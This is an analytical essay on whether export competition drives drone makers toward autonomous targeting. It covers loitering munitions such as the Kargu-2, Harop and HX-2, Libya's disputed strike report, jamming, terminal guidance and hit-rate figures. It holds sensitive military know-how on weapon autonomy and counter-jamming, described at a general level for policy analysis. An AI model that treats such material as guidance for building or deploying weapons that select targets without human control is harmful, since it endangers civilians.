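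American and Israeli companies compete with Turkish ones mainly in Europe. Poland bought 24 TB2s, then leased Reapers and ordered the newer American SkyGuardian. Romania ordered 18 TB2s from Baykar and three Watchkeeper X drones from Israel's Elbit Systems. By April 2026 it was reportedly close to cancelling the Israeli order because of delays. Germany chose the Israeli Heron TP and later ordered eight American SeaGuardians for €1.9 billion. Several other NATO members, including Belgium, Denmark and the Netherlands, have only American aircraft of this type in service or on order. The only clear order on the list for a European company's drones is Spain's, for nine SIRTAPs from Airbus.

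Politics can reverse a buyer's choice of supplier. Serbia, which had Chinese CH-92s, planned to buy TB2s but angrily dropped the deal after Turkey delivered some to Kosovo. In 2026 it opened a plant to assemble Israeli drones. Serbia had several suppliers to choose from, but the quality of Baykar's targeting software had little to do with the outcome.

None of the reasons Drone Wars gives for purchases or complaints concerns autonomy. Serbia picked the CH-92 because it suited Serbia's own drone programme, and Jordan was reportedly unhappy with its CH-4s' performance and put them up for sale. Kazakhstan appears to have bought its Wing Loongs for prestige, and Kyrgyzstan and Turkmenistan may have bought TB2s for the same reason. Crisis Group's *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports* (2024) says that the TB2 generally costs less or performs better than its rivals. Buyers have also won a share of the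 manufacturing. Saudi Arabia's Akıncı contracts include local production, and Kazakhstan agreed in May 2026 to host a plant for Anka drones. This evidence does not rule out autonomy as a selling point, because campaigners who track strikes and deliveries seldom see tender documents. But sellers evidently have several other ways to win sales, and all these aircraft are remotely piloted.

Loitering munitions are closer to autonomous targeting than armed reusable drones are. JNS's *Israel the world leader in kamikaze drone sales, study finds* reports that Israel leads sales of loitering munitions in the CNAS data, while Turkey leads sales of armed reusable drones. Molly Campbell, who compiled the dataset, found that foreign interest in loitering munitions grew rapidly only after Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenian forces in 2020, some thirty years after the technology appeared.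 Campbell doubted that Israel would keep its lead, because China, Turkey and Iran now offer cheap military drones.

SIPRI's numbers are probably least reliable for loitering munitions. If 16,822 is the world total, Israel, China and every other exporter outside the top five delivered just 359 drones of all kinds in four years. That seems low for a group that includes the leading seller of loitering munitions, which armies buy in batches and use up. SIPRI records a deal only when it has reliable public information, and buyers have good reasons to keep their stocks secret. Competition over these weapons, which matter most to the question, may therefore be larger than the records show, and the limits of 17 and 7 per cent apply only to deliveries SIPRI found.

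Israel's position also shows that buyers are not always free to switch suppliers, even when others are available. George and colleagues note a growing reluctance to buy Israeli arms because of civilian deaths in Gaza, yet Israel's total arms exports in 2021–25 were 56 per cent higher than in the previous five years. Some customers presumably looked for another supplier and found no equivalent.

### Ukraine's entry

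Ukraine is the most important potential newcomer, because its companies already sell domestic buyers cheap drones with terminal guidance. The government largely halted arms exports after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, to keep weapons for its own army. In September 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine would begin controlled exports.

The following month OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, described drone production as one of the most promising parts of Ukraine's economy, with considerable potential for exports. But RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, concluded in November that Ukraine could not yet be a source of drones for Western countries and was unlikely to have a surplus soon. So at the end of 2025 Ukraine had decided to export drones but had few to spare. The SIPRI data for 2021–25 show Ukraine's total arms exports down by 66 per cent, with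 China, India and Qatar as the main customers, which does not suggest that a drone trade was beginning.

That beginning could easily be missing from trade records. Small FPV drones are below SIPRI's threshold, and so are the guidance modules that Ukrainian companies supply to other manufacturers. Ukraine can also sell designs without shipping drones. RUSI points to Project LYRA, an agreement to produce some models jointly with Britain. SIPRI attributes exports of jointly produced weapons to the country of final assembly, so a large Ukrainian-designed drone finished in a British factory would count as a British export.

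If Ukrainian companies do enter the market on a large scale, they could change what sellers compete over. Turkish and Chinese makers of large drones sell remotely piloted aircraft and compete on price, delivery and politics. A Ukrainian company would offer a cheap expendable drone with guidance that works through jamming and years of combat use behind it. Foreign rivals might then have to match the guidance to remain competitive, which would be supply push, as in the fixed-price example. But their customers might equally have asked for it after watching the war, even without Ukrainian exports.

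### How a small share could shape designs

A few hundred drones sold against competitors can matter more to a manufacturer than thousands supplied as aid, because its designers try to satisfy whoever pays the company. Baykar made $2.2 billion from exports in 2025, according to Noon Post. That is more than a fifth of Turkey's defence exports, which totalled $10 billion according to a Reuters review in ThePrint. Baykar lists contracts with 36 countries for the TB2 and 16 for the Akıncı, so it can rarely afford to build an aircraft around one customer's wishes. A feature that wins orders in a few countries will tend to become standard for the rest.

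Single orders are also large relative to the market. SIPRI's *International arms transfers* describes competition in most major arms markets as "intense", with few potential buyers for large volumes and some willingness among buyers to switch suppliers, so one or two contracts can transform an exporter's results. If Baykar delivers all 60 Bayraktar TB3s and 12 Akıncıs in its agreement with Indonesia, they will equal nearly a fifth of the number of drones Turkey exported in four years. A company competing for an order of that size has a strong reason to add something that might help win it.

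Wartime demand can also shape the export market. A company making thousands of drones for a war has the income, test results and factory to make that version its standard product, and foreign customers may then buy it. If Auterion, for example, later offers buyers in Asia or the Gulf the terminal guidance it supplies for Ukraine's Shrikes, competition will have helped spread the feature but won't have caused its development.

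## What sellers advertise and what their weapons do

Competition between sellers can make weapons more autonomous only if autonomy wins orders. To show that it does, researchers would need evidence that a company advertises autonomous targeting, that the drone it delivers can do it, and that the buyer chose the drone for that reason. There is plenty of evidence about advertising, much less about what the software does, and hardly any about why buyers chose their drones.

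### A count of 24 loitering munitions

In the broadest public comparison, from 2023, Bode and Watts studied 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten countries. Israeli companies made eight of them and American companies four. The rest came from Australia, Britain, China, Poland, Russia, South Korea, Taiwan and Turkey. Bode and Watts chose products from established leaders and newer producers, weapons used in recent wars, and a few that never entered service. They left out Iranian designs such as the Shahed 136, partly because they had too little information about how autonomous these weapons were. This was a sensible way to find informative cases, but the results can't show what share of the market has a given feature.

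Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (2023) records separately how each weapon flies, how it attacks and what its operator controls. Watts and Bode used material from manufacturers and defence ministries where possible, and filled gaps from press reports, other catalogues and social media. They had not seen any of the weapons tested, and asked readers to treat the entries as "indicative". The catalogue therefore mainly records what sellers chose to publish.

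All 24 weapons appeared to have some automated navigation. At least eight appeared to have software that recognises targets or other objects. Most of the weapons reportedly let the operator call off an attack as well as approve it.

A weapon with recognition software can still require human approval before it attacks. The Drone 40, made by the Australian company DefendTex, is one of the eight weapons with such software, yet DefendTex said that its systems "will never be autonomous" and would not attack without a person's confirmation. The same software could also be used in a drone that attacks without approval, which is why Bode and Watts saw latent autonomy in many of these weapons.

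The clearest exceptions to human approval were weapons that home in on radar signals. Besides Israel's Harpy, the catalogue includes Taiwan's Chien Hsiang, which analysts believe could attack a radar without a person's approval. A Taiwanese state agency developed it, Taiwan's air force allocated about $2.5 billion to the programme, and Taiwan is the only listed user, so competition for foreign orders is unlikely to explain its autonomy.

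The number of countries making loitering munitions more than doubled between 2017 and mid-2022, Bode and Watts noted in a summary of their work. Sellers still rarely advertised autonomous targeting openly in 2023, though this should have become common as their numbers grew if competition had quickly rewarded the feature. Companies may have been preparing autonomous modes without advertising them, so this is evidence only against the idea that more sellers soon lead to open competition over autonomous attack.

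No later catalogue of the same kind seems to exist, and evidence about newer weapons comes from individual products. In 2023, Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 weapons, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2. By 2026, sellers were advertising artificial intelligence even in small, cheap drones.

### What "autonomous" means in a brochure

Sellers often call a weapon "fully autonomous" even though a person has picked its target. WB Group of Poland advertised a "fully autonomous attack mode" for its Warmate, but in that mode the drone follows a selected target by video. Elbit Systems of Israel called its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" and added that it strikes "operator-designated targets". Both descriptions fit terminal guidance. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, likewise observed that companies in the industry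 talk up autonomy that often amounts to a weapon correcting its flight toward a target that an operator has identified.

AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertised a similar ability. Once an operator designates a target, the drone tracks it even if it moves. The company's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". His remark, which Bode and Watts cite from a January 2023 news report, concerns what the company could build and does not establish that any customer had received such a mode.

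If Nawabi was right, engineering was no longer the main obstacle to making an autonomous mode a standard product. Customers may not have wanted the mode enough, or American policy may have discouraged the company from selling it.

Newer sales material comes from more countries but is no easier to interpret. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) describes a module from Xuzhou Shuotai Technology, a small Chinese company, that supposedly gives a ten-inch attack quadcopter "autonomous target recognition". Recognition is only part of an attack, and the claim doesn't specify who approves the strike. The institute thinks the company is probably seeking contracts with China's army, in which case the advertisement is evidence of competition within China.

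Another Chinese company, Skyfend, took its Thunder interceptor to an arms fair in Riyadh in 2026, clearly to attract foreign customers. According to UAS Vision's *China’s SKYFEND Presents Thunder Interceptor Drone and RER System* (2026), the interceptor can engage small drones "without constant operator input". That description fits both an interceptor that chases each target after an operator approves it and one that needs no approval after launch.

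According to Mandal (2026), in *DSA 2026*, a representative of Russia's arms export agency promoting the Kalashnikov Rus-PE loitering munition in Kuala Lumpur emphasised its two-kilogram warhead and dual guidance system. The American company DZYNE advertises its expendable Blitz drone for "autonomous operations", but Chomsky (2026), in *DZYNE unveils Blitz Group 1 unmanned aircraft for affordable mass*, reports that the design reflects the priorities of the US Department of Defense. The drone's autonomy is therefore at least partly a response to domestic demand, and "autonomous operations" could mean only that it flies without a pilot.

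| Product | What the seller advertises | Who selects the individual target |
|---|---|---|
| Warmate, Poland | "Fully autonomous attack mode" | Operator |
| SkyStriker, Israel | "Fully autonomous" munition | Operator |
| Switchblade, United States | Tracks a moving target by itself | Operator |
| Shuotai module, China | "Autonomous target recognition" | Unclear |
| Thunder interceptor, China | Engages "without constant operator input" | Unclear |

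Some of the least reliable sellers make the boldest claims. In 2026, Australia's ABC News found Chinese traders on the shopping site Alibaba whose public listings described drones as pesticide sprayers or mapping aircraft. Their product catalogues described the same drones as "suicide attack drones" capable of "autonomous locking" on people, buildings and vehicles, Tom's Hardware reports. One seller told ABC that what customers did with a purchase had "nothing to do with us", according to Small Wars Journal. Alibaba removed the listings.

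These traders evidently used autonomy to attract foreign buyers, but nobody has shown that their drones could do what the catalogues described. "Locking" may again mean following a target that an operator has picked. The advertised drones may not even exist. After Motherboard reported on an earlier Alibaba listing for a copy of an Iranian drone, a person who claimed to own the company wrote in January 2024 that it had no such product and that its sales staff had taken the pictures and information from the internet to attract customers for batteries. This denial isn't reliable either, because the person feared prison and had an obvious reason to deny selling weapons.

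### The Kargu-2 before and after Libya

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a seven-kilogram quadcopter that can fly for about half an hour and dive onto a target up to ten kilometres away. The Turkish armed forces have had it since 2018. STM advertised it at the time as an "autonomous rotary wing attack drone" with "both autonomous and manual modes". The Independent reported that STM also claimed the drone used machine learning to classify objects and to "select and engage targets", which would be autonomous targeting if taken at face value.

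Other parts of STM's advertising describe a more modest capability. In a 2018 video, the company promised that the drone could "fire-and-forget" after an operator entered the target's coordinates, so a person chose where it would strike. The video also appears to show the drone identifying a parked pick-up truck before hitting it, but a viewer can't tell whether someone approved the truck as a target.

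It is also uncertain how far the work had progressed. C4Defence's *Kargu on Export Way* (2020), a Turkish trade article published that June, reported that the Kargu had passed tests in tropical, desert and tundra conditions and was attracting foreign interest. It also said that autonomous use of loitering munitions was still being studied. STM may have advertised the mode before it was ready, though the remark was about loitering munitions in general.

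In March 2021 the Kargu-2 became the best-known example of a possible autonomous attack. The source was one paragraph in the UN's *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a report of more than 500 pages. A year earlier, forces of Libya's UN-backed government had driven back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones then "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops.

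In that paragraph, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes in full, the panel did not specify which weapon struck which target. It attributed the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" to autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, but a drone flying to preset coordinates could do that too. The panel's next phrase, "fire, forget and find", suggests that the drone searched for its own target, but it describes a capability and does not establish that anyone used it in a particular strike.

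Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel also did not say for certain that these weapons killed anyone. Witnesses could not have settled whether the weapons were acting autonomously. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that an autonomous drone looks just like any other from the ground. Flight logs, the software settings or the operator's account might settle the question, but none of these is public.

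The panel's description also resembles STM's advertising. If the experts relied on the company's claims, their description is not independent evidence of what the drone could do.

Turkish officials and STM denied the allegation. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said Turkish forces had clear procedures for giving the final order to strike. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* adds that the allegation came from people whose names the panel kept confidential. STM's chief executive said the drone could not select and attack a target "unless an operator pushes the button", but he acknowledged that it used artificial intelligence to tell people, animals and vehicles apart.

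STM then stopped calling the Kargu "autonomous" in its sales material. It claimed autonomy only for navigation and wrote that an operator fully performs each strike, but it still advertised automatic target recognition. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed the wording but not the technology. This fits a pattern they quote from a British parliamentary inquiry: manufacturers play up autonomy in marketing and play it down when bodies such as the United Nations examine it. If Bode and Watts are right, STM either exaggerated what the drone could do at first or understated it later.

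### Selling the Kargu without the word

Sales of the Kargu grew after STM's denial, which suggests that buyers did not want the drone mainly because it could attack by itself. Before an arms fair in South Africa in September 2022, STM said that it was discussing the drone with 20 countries, according to Shephard Media's *African militaries show interest in Kargu but Japan may remain elusive*. By June 2025, more than ten countries were using the version with an anti-personnel warhead, and STM's *Second Export Success of KARGU with Armour-Piercing Warhead* (2025) announced another foreign contract for a version that can pierce armour.

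The first European sale followed in January 2026, to an unnamed member of both NATO and the European Union. STM's announcement, *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026), also covers the Alpagu, a smaller fixed-wing munition. STM will fit both weapons to armoured vehicles and connect them to the customer's command software. Its general manager, Özgür Güleryüz, attributed the company's export success to proven performance in real operations and described the contract as an "integration and software project". STM also advertises artificial intelligence, swarming and resistance to jamming, but says that both weapons detect and engage targets "entirely under operator control".

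STM's sales may have other explanations. The war in Ukraine increased demand for loitering munitions of every kind, and the Libya allegation gave the Kargu worldwide publicity. Some customers may not have believed the denial, or may have heard something different in private. The sales show that a company can export this type of weapon successfully while publicly promising human control, but they don't show what would have happened if STM had kept its old brochure.

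The word "autonomous" has also started to return. Army Recognition (2026), a trade site, described the European order as one for "autonomous strike drones". In November 2026, Turkish security forces received the first of STM's Alkan drones, formerly called the Kargu FPV, which pilots fly by camera. Anadolu Ajansı's *Milli kamikaze FPV "STM ALKAN" Türk güvenlik güçlerinin envanterine girdi*, a news agency report based on STM's statement, has a heading about "autonomous" strikes, but the text below it describes a drone controlled by an operator. Counting only headings would therefore show an increase in autonomy that the description does not support.

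STM's next design, the Tirpan, may come closer to autonomous targeting. It is a loitering munition meant to attack enemy drone operators, and TurDef's *SAHA EXPO 2026* (2026) infers that it will home in on their radio signals. The Turkish government's procurement agency signed the development deal, so the first customer is domestic, although STM may well export the weapon later.

### The Blowfish and the American warning

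In November 2019, the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including for lethal strikes. Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) described this as the first time a senior Pentagon official had acknowledged such sales. Esper's claim was about how the drones were marketed, although other writers have often treated the speech as proof that China exports autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) noted that he stressed the word "advertised", which suggested some doubt about whether the drones could do what their makers claimed.

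Esper did not name a drone, but press reports connected his remark with the Blowfish A2, according to FlightGlobal. The Blowfish is a series of small uncrewed helicopters from the Chinese company Ziyan, and Defense One pointed to the newer A3, which can carry a machine gun. Ziyan's advertising said that it "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including reconnaissance and "targeted precision strikes". Those words could describe a helicopter that flies itself to coordinates and fires at them, or one that finds its own targets.

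Ziyan also makes a more specific claim, but it concerns navigation more than targeting. According to Army Recognition, a group of Blowfish drones that loses its signal from the ground can still fly in formation and avoid each other. This could help a buyer whose radio links were failing.

The evidence of sales is better but incomplete. Gregory Allen, a Pentagon official writing for CNAS in February 2019, reported that Ziyan was negotiating with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia over the A2. Air Recognition's *MAKS 2019* (2019) reported that forces in the United Arab Emirates were introducing a military version of the A3. Neither report shows which software the Emirati drones had or whether the promise of autonomy mattered to the buyer. There is no confirmed case of a Blowfish selecting and attacking a target by itself.

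Ziyan has since tried to appeal to the Gulf through local support as well. In February 2026 it gave a local company, AxisNova, responsibility for supporting the Blowfish in the Middle East for ten years. Hannam (2026), in *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations*, reports that the terms cover technical support, after-sales service and the management of regional operations. This investment in local service suggests that Ziyan does not expect customers to choose on autonomy alone.

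### Buyers who want a person in charge

The American company Fortem Technologies makes the DroneHunter, which catches other drones in a net. Its co-founder Adam Robertson told Undark, in *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?*, that "without exception, our customers want a human in that loop". In the company's demonstration, a person authorised the hunt, and then radar and software directed the chase. Fortem has sold the system to Ukraine under a direct agreement, with an export licence from the State Department.

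Autonomy is easier to justify for shooting down drones than for most other attacks, because the targets carry nobody, the defender has little time and a mistaken capture does far less harm than a mistaken explosion. If customers want a person to approve even these attacks, they might insist on it more strongly for weapons aimed at people. But Robertson speaks for one company and had a reason to reassure journalists and licensing officials. Customers who wanted no human approval may also have gone to another seller, perhaps one with a pitch more like Skyfend's.

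An operator's control can also improve a weapon's performance. Israel Aerospace Industries advertises that the operator of its Harop munition can abort a dive and use the same munition to attack again. Aborting a mistaken attack can therefore save the munition as well as a bystander's life. Unlike the older Harpy, the Harop carries a camera, so its operator can also choose targets that emit no radio signal.

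Sellers have reasons to stress the operator's role. WB Group wrote that the operator of a Warmate "has full control and bears full responsibility". This claim may reassure an army that wants command over its weapons, but it places the blame for a bad strike on the customer. Bode and Watts suggest that STM adopted its language about human control to limit damage to its reputation. Sellers' promises of control, like their promises of autonomy, are therefore weak evidence of what buyers want.

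Some weapons let a customer decide after the purchase whether to attack autonomously or with a human operator. The Mini Harpy, another Israeli munition, can reportedly use one sensor to attack a radar autonomously, or a camera to let a human operator attack a target that emits no signal, so a sale alone doesn't show which mode the army wanted.

### What records of bids would add

The closest thing to a public comparison of winners and losers comes from the American home market. The Switchblade 300 and Textron's Battlehawk both competed for orders under a US Army programme for small loitering munitions that began in 2008, and the Switchblade won most of them. Of the two, only the Switchblade is among the eight weapons in the 2023 catalogue that seemed to have recognition software. This doesn't show that better software won the orders, because the catalogue draws on descriptions published years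 after the competition began, and Bode and Watts give no reason for the army's choice. South Korea's Devil Killer also seemed to have recognition software, but it apparently failed to win enough orders to enter mass production.

Tender documents could resolve this kind of ambiguity. Suppose a ministry scores two munitions out of 100 for price, delivery, range, targeting software and other criteria. Seller A wins by 78 points to 74, with 9 points for software against seller B's 3. Without the software scores, B would have won by 71 to 69. Researchers could then conclude that software decided the purchase, and they could check the scoring rules to see whether the points were for tracking a target that an operator had picked or for finding one without an operator.

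A feature can also be essential to a buyer without deciding which bidder wins. If a ministry accepts only drones that can follow a moving vehicle, every serious bidder will offer that feature, and price may decide the winner. If it accepts only drones that require human confirmation, a more autonomous product cannot win. A researcher would need the list of mandatory requirements to see either effect, because a list of completed sales would not show it.

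Records of lost bids would be even more useful for testing supply push, because they would show what companies learned from losing. If a ministry told a losing seller that its drone's human approval step made attacks too slow, and the seller's next model had no such step, that would be direct evidence that competition had reduced human control. If losing sellers mostly heard that they were too expensive or could not deliver in time, they would have little reason to change the targeting software.

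Ministries also hold evidence about what they received. Turkish security forces took the Alkan only after acceptance tests, which are common for new weapons. The test plan would show whether the drone had to find a vehicle by itself or only keep tracking one that a pilot had picked. Armies have good reason to keep such documents secret, since an enemy could learn from them how to hide.

STM's European contract would be a good case to examine, because the buyer, a NATO and EU member, probably had several suppliers to choose from and may have to account for the purchase to its parliament. STM now promises operator control over both detection and engagement. If the customer required this, the promise helped win the order. If the customer asked for a mode that needs no operator and STM agreed to supply one, STM would have been competing in the way the claim about exporters describes, but its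 public brochure would not show it.

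## Jamming, doctrine and home orders as other explanations

Radio jamming, armies' policies on human judgment and large orders from companies' own governments could each make drones more autonomous even if no seller had a foreign rival. Ukrainian companies, for example, developed terminal guidance for small drones while their government largely barred them from exporting weapons. They competed with one another for Ukrainian orders, and some may have hoped to export later, but foreign customers can hardly have been the main reason for the work.

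### How jamming defeats a piloted drone

The pilot of an FPV drone sends commands by radio and steers by the video that comes back. A jammer drowns out the signal with powerful noise on the same frequencies. The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The paper describes portable Russian jammers that protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable vehicle or gun, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes about 11 seconds to cross the last 300 metres. If the pilot loses control for those seconds, the drone will probably miss, especially if the target is moving. Hills and buildings can also cut the link, and Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones.

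Terminal guidance can let a pilot lock on to a target before the drone reaches a jammer. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, also helps when jamming starts on the way to the target. The pilot watches the signal quality on the screen, and if it collapses, a cruise-control mode holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through the jamming. The pilot then finds a target and locks on, and the onboard computer steers the dive. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module takes over for the last 500 metres, so a pilot can lock on well outside the range of a jammer that reaches 300 metres. In NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), reporters watch a test pilot select a moving car and let go of the control stick while the drone flies itself to the car.

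Most footage of such attacks comes from the makers or the Ukrainian army. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes a video feed, intercepted by Russian forces, in which a Ukrainian drone continues its attack after losing the signal. Neither the maker nor the army chose this footage, so it is better evidence than a sales video, though it shows only one attack.

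In all of these cases the pilot picks the target. Ukraine's long-range drones come closest to losing the link before anyone has seen the target, because they have to cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. According to CSIS's interviews, some of these drones follow a route of more than 1,000 points by comparing camera images with stored maps and satellite pictures. Yet an operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that reportedly carried out most of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, described its final approach as mainly manual, even at targets more than 1,250 kilometres away. Analysts select those fixed targets beforehand. Ukraine has therefore responded to very wide jamming by making navigation autonomous, while people still choose what to hit.

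A few designs go further. ZIR System, another Ukrainian company, is working towards drones that can fly into a specified zone without communications, then find and attack targets there. *The Uninhabited War in Ukraine*, from the London defence institute IISS, mentions claims that Ukraine's GOGOL-M, which carries FPV drones into range, can identify and engage targets autonomously, but says confirmed technical details are limited. If these systems work as their developers intend, they will be autonomous weapons developed to meet a wartime need.

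### Hit rates with and without guidance

CSIS reports that guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. Several people in different military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, which come from interviews rather than a trial in which the same pilots attacked similar targets with and without guidance. CSIS summarises the gain as three- to fourfold, but its ranges imply a gain of 3.5 to eight times. A strike counts as a hit if it lands within what operators call a reasonable radius, so a hit may damage a tank without destroying it.

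The benefit depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without guidance, so reaching 70 to 80 per cent would multiply their success rate by 1.4 to 2.7. An army with many novices gains much more. This matters in Ukraine, which has far fewer soldiers than Russia and whose military's central aim is to take its own people out of direct combat. Soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day. The shortage of people is therefore a second source of demand for autonomy, and it would remain even without Russian jamming.

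Results for the HX-2, a strike drone from the German company Helsing, vary much more. Helsing (2026) claims hit rates at or very close to 100 per cent in military tests in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Militarnyi's *WELT* cites a German newspaper's report on a Ukrainian document that recorded five hits in 14 cases. razomua.media's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* reports that result from a NATO exercise.

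| Weapon and setting | Hit rate | Who supplied the figure |
|---|---:|---|
| FPV drones without guidance, Ukraine | 10–20% | Army and industry interviewees |
| The same, with highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | Front-line operators |
| Drones with guidance, Ukraine | 70–80% | Army and industry interviewees |
| HX-2, Ukraine | 36% (5 of 14) | Ukrainian document, via Welt |
| HX-2, exercise in Lithuania | 88% (15 of 17) | razomua.media |
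| HX-2, tests in three countries | Close to 100% | Helsing |

With so few attacks, chance could have changed the HX-2's hit rates substantially. If each attack were an independent trial, five hits in 14 would fit a true rate between about 13 and 65 per cent, and 15 in 17 would fit one between about 64 and 99 per cent. These ranges barely overlap, so conditions at the front probably made some difference.

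It is also unclear how much of the poor result was due to the guidance. Some HX-2s lacked their AI terminal guidance, according to an internal German military presentation reported in The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*, which cites Bloomberg. Helsing disputes the reported pause in orders. It told Kyiv Post it was confident that its test results would carry over to the battlefield, including under jamming. By July 2026 it was more cautious, telling the German broadcaster DW that too few HX-2s had flown at the front for a fundamental assessment.

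### Keeping the pilot with a cable

A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies. Commands and video travel through the cable, so a jammer has no radio signal to drown out, and the pilot can see the target and change course until impact. The cable also works behind hills that would block a radio signal. But the drone has to carry the spool, which leaves less weight for explosives or batteries, and the cable can snag or break. According to IISS, Russia, with more money for experiments, has been able to invest heavily in fibre-optic FPV drones.

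Defense Daily's *Drone Dominance Program Round Two Likely To Include More Complex Missions* reports that a fibre-optic version of the Shrike scored 99.3 in the first round of a Pentagon competition. The British company Skycutter entered it together with the Shrike's Ukrainian manufacturer, Skyfall. Auterion equips Skyfall's Shrikes with terminal guidance for Ukraine. The range missions in that round involved no jamming, so the score does not measure how well the cable resists jamming. Still, the result shows that a drone controlled by a person throughout can do extremely well when a demanding foreign buyer compares products side by side.

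Armies have other ways to protect the link. Both sides in Ukraine use flying relays, and some heavy Ukrainian drones carry satellite internet terminals. The V-BATs that Shield AI first sent to Ukraine relied more on changing frequencies and a stronger signal than on autonomy. Jamming therefore creates a need for some countermeasure, but not necessarily terminal guidance. A drone flown by cable still needs its own trained pilot. If an army turns down a workable cable because it has too few pilots, that shortage explains its choice of autonomy better than jamming does.

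### From military need to export

If customers' needs come first, the usual order should be a military problem, a prototype, use by the forces with that problem, and then an offer to other countries. Three systems allow a rough check of this order.

The Fourth Law's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, moved into weapons after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The company's guidance module was already in serial production and in use at the front when CSIS interviewed it, in early 2025 at the latest. In 2024 Ukraine's army began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about 0.5 per cent of that year's nearly two million. Breaking Defense (2025) cites an estimate by CSIS's Kateryna Bondar that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. But ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a survey from June 2025, found only limited AI functions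 on both sides. Kyiv announced controlled exports in September 2025, so The Fourth Law could hardly have exported complete weapons before its module was in use at home.

Helsing's timeline differs because its first customer was foreign. Rozouvan (2025), in *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development*, traces the company's work with Ukraine to 24 February 2024 and reports that it committed to making strike drones that resist jamming. Helsing first supplied the HF-1, which it developed with a Ukrainian manufacturer. In December 2024 it unveiled the HX-2, promising "full electronic warfare and jamming resistance" (Helsing, 2024). In February 2025 it announced that 6,000 HX-2s would go to Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO allies test German AI drone as Ukraine already destroys Russian equipment* (2025).

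The German army came later. It announced two contracts for loitering munitions in April 2025, and Helsing confirmed in July that the HX-2 was among them (Fiorenza, *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*). The HX-2 and the Virtus, from the rival German company Stark, passed live-fire trials in November 2026. Höller expects the first deliveries by the end of the year (*German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year*, 2026).

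The HX-2 is not a product of export rivalry, though a test that looked only at whether exports preceded home use would count it as one. Ukraine was facing jamming before Helsing had the drone, and the deliveries are a tied transfer because the German government pays for them. Helsing reportedly takes no profit on them. It may still want the combat record for later sales, but that would be a reason to supply Ukraine however the drone was guided.

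In DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026), a Ukrainian commander says the HX-2 can identify targets by itself, and the pilot confirms one before the drone continues on its own. The commander also says it is vulnerable to electronic warfare, like most drones, which is hard to reconcile with what Helsing promised at launch. Removing the confirmation step would make the HX-2 an autonomous weapon, perhaps with little new engineering. The step remains after more than a year of deliveries to Ukraine, which faces intense jamming.

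It is harder to tell which explanation fits the Russian Lancet. ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, first showed this loitering munition in 2019. Russian forces had used it in Syria by 2021, and Russia was promoting an export version by 2024. CEPA, another Washington think tank, reported evidence of almost 1,500 Lancet strikes in roughly the first eight months of 2024, so Russia's own forces were using the weapon heavily around the time the export version appeared. None of this establishes when or why the Lancet gained software that recognises targets. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence in material on the Lancet-3 in 2023, after more than a year of jamming in Ukraine, but work on the software may have begun before the invasion.

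| | The Fourth Law's module | Helsing's HX-2 | Lancet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military need | Jamming and too few pilots, from 2022 | Drones for Ukraine that resist jamming, by 2024 | Unclear for the software |
| First product | By early 2025 | December 2024 | 2019, for the aircraft |
| First use by home forces | By early 2025 | German deliveries due by end of 2026 | By 2021 |
| First foreign offer | Probably after September 2025 | Ukraine, by February 2025 | By 2024 |

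### What armies' policies ask of people

An army's doctrine could lead to more autonomy if commanders decided that machines should do more and asked industry for suitable weapons, but it could also hold autonomy back. If doctrine mattered more than competition among sellers, armies with different doctrines should be buying noticeably different drones.

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines much as the ICRC does. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of these weapons before development and again before fielding. "Appropriate" judgment can mean approving each target, but it can also mean deciding where and when to switch a weapon on.

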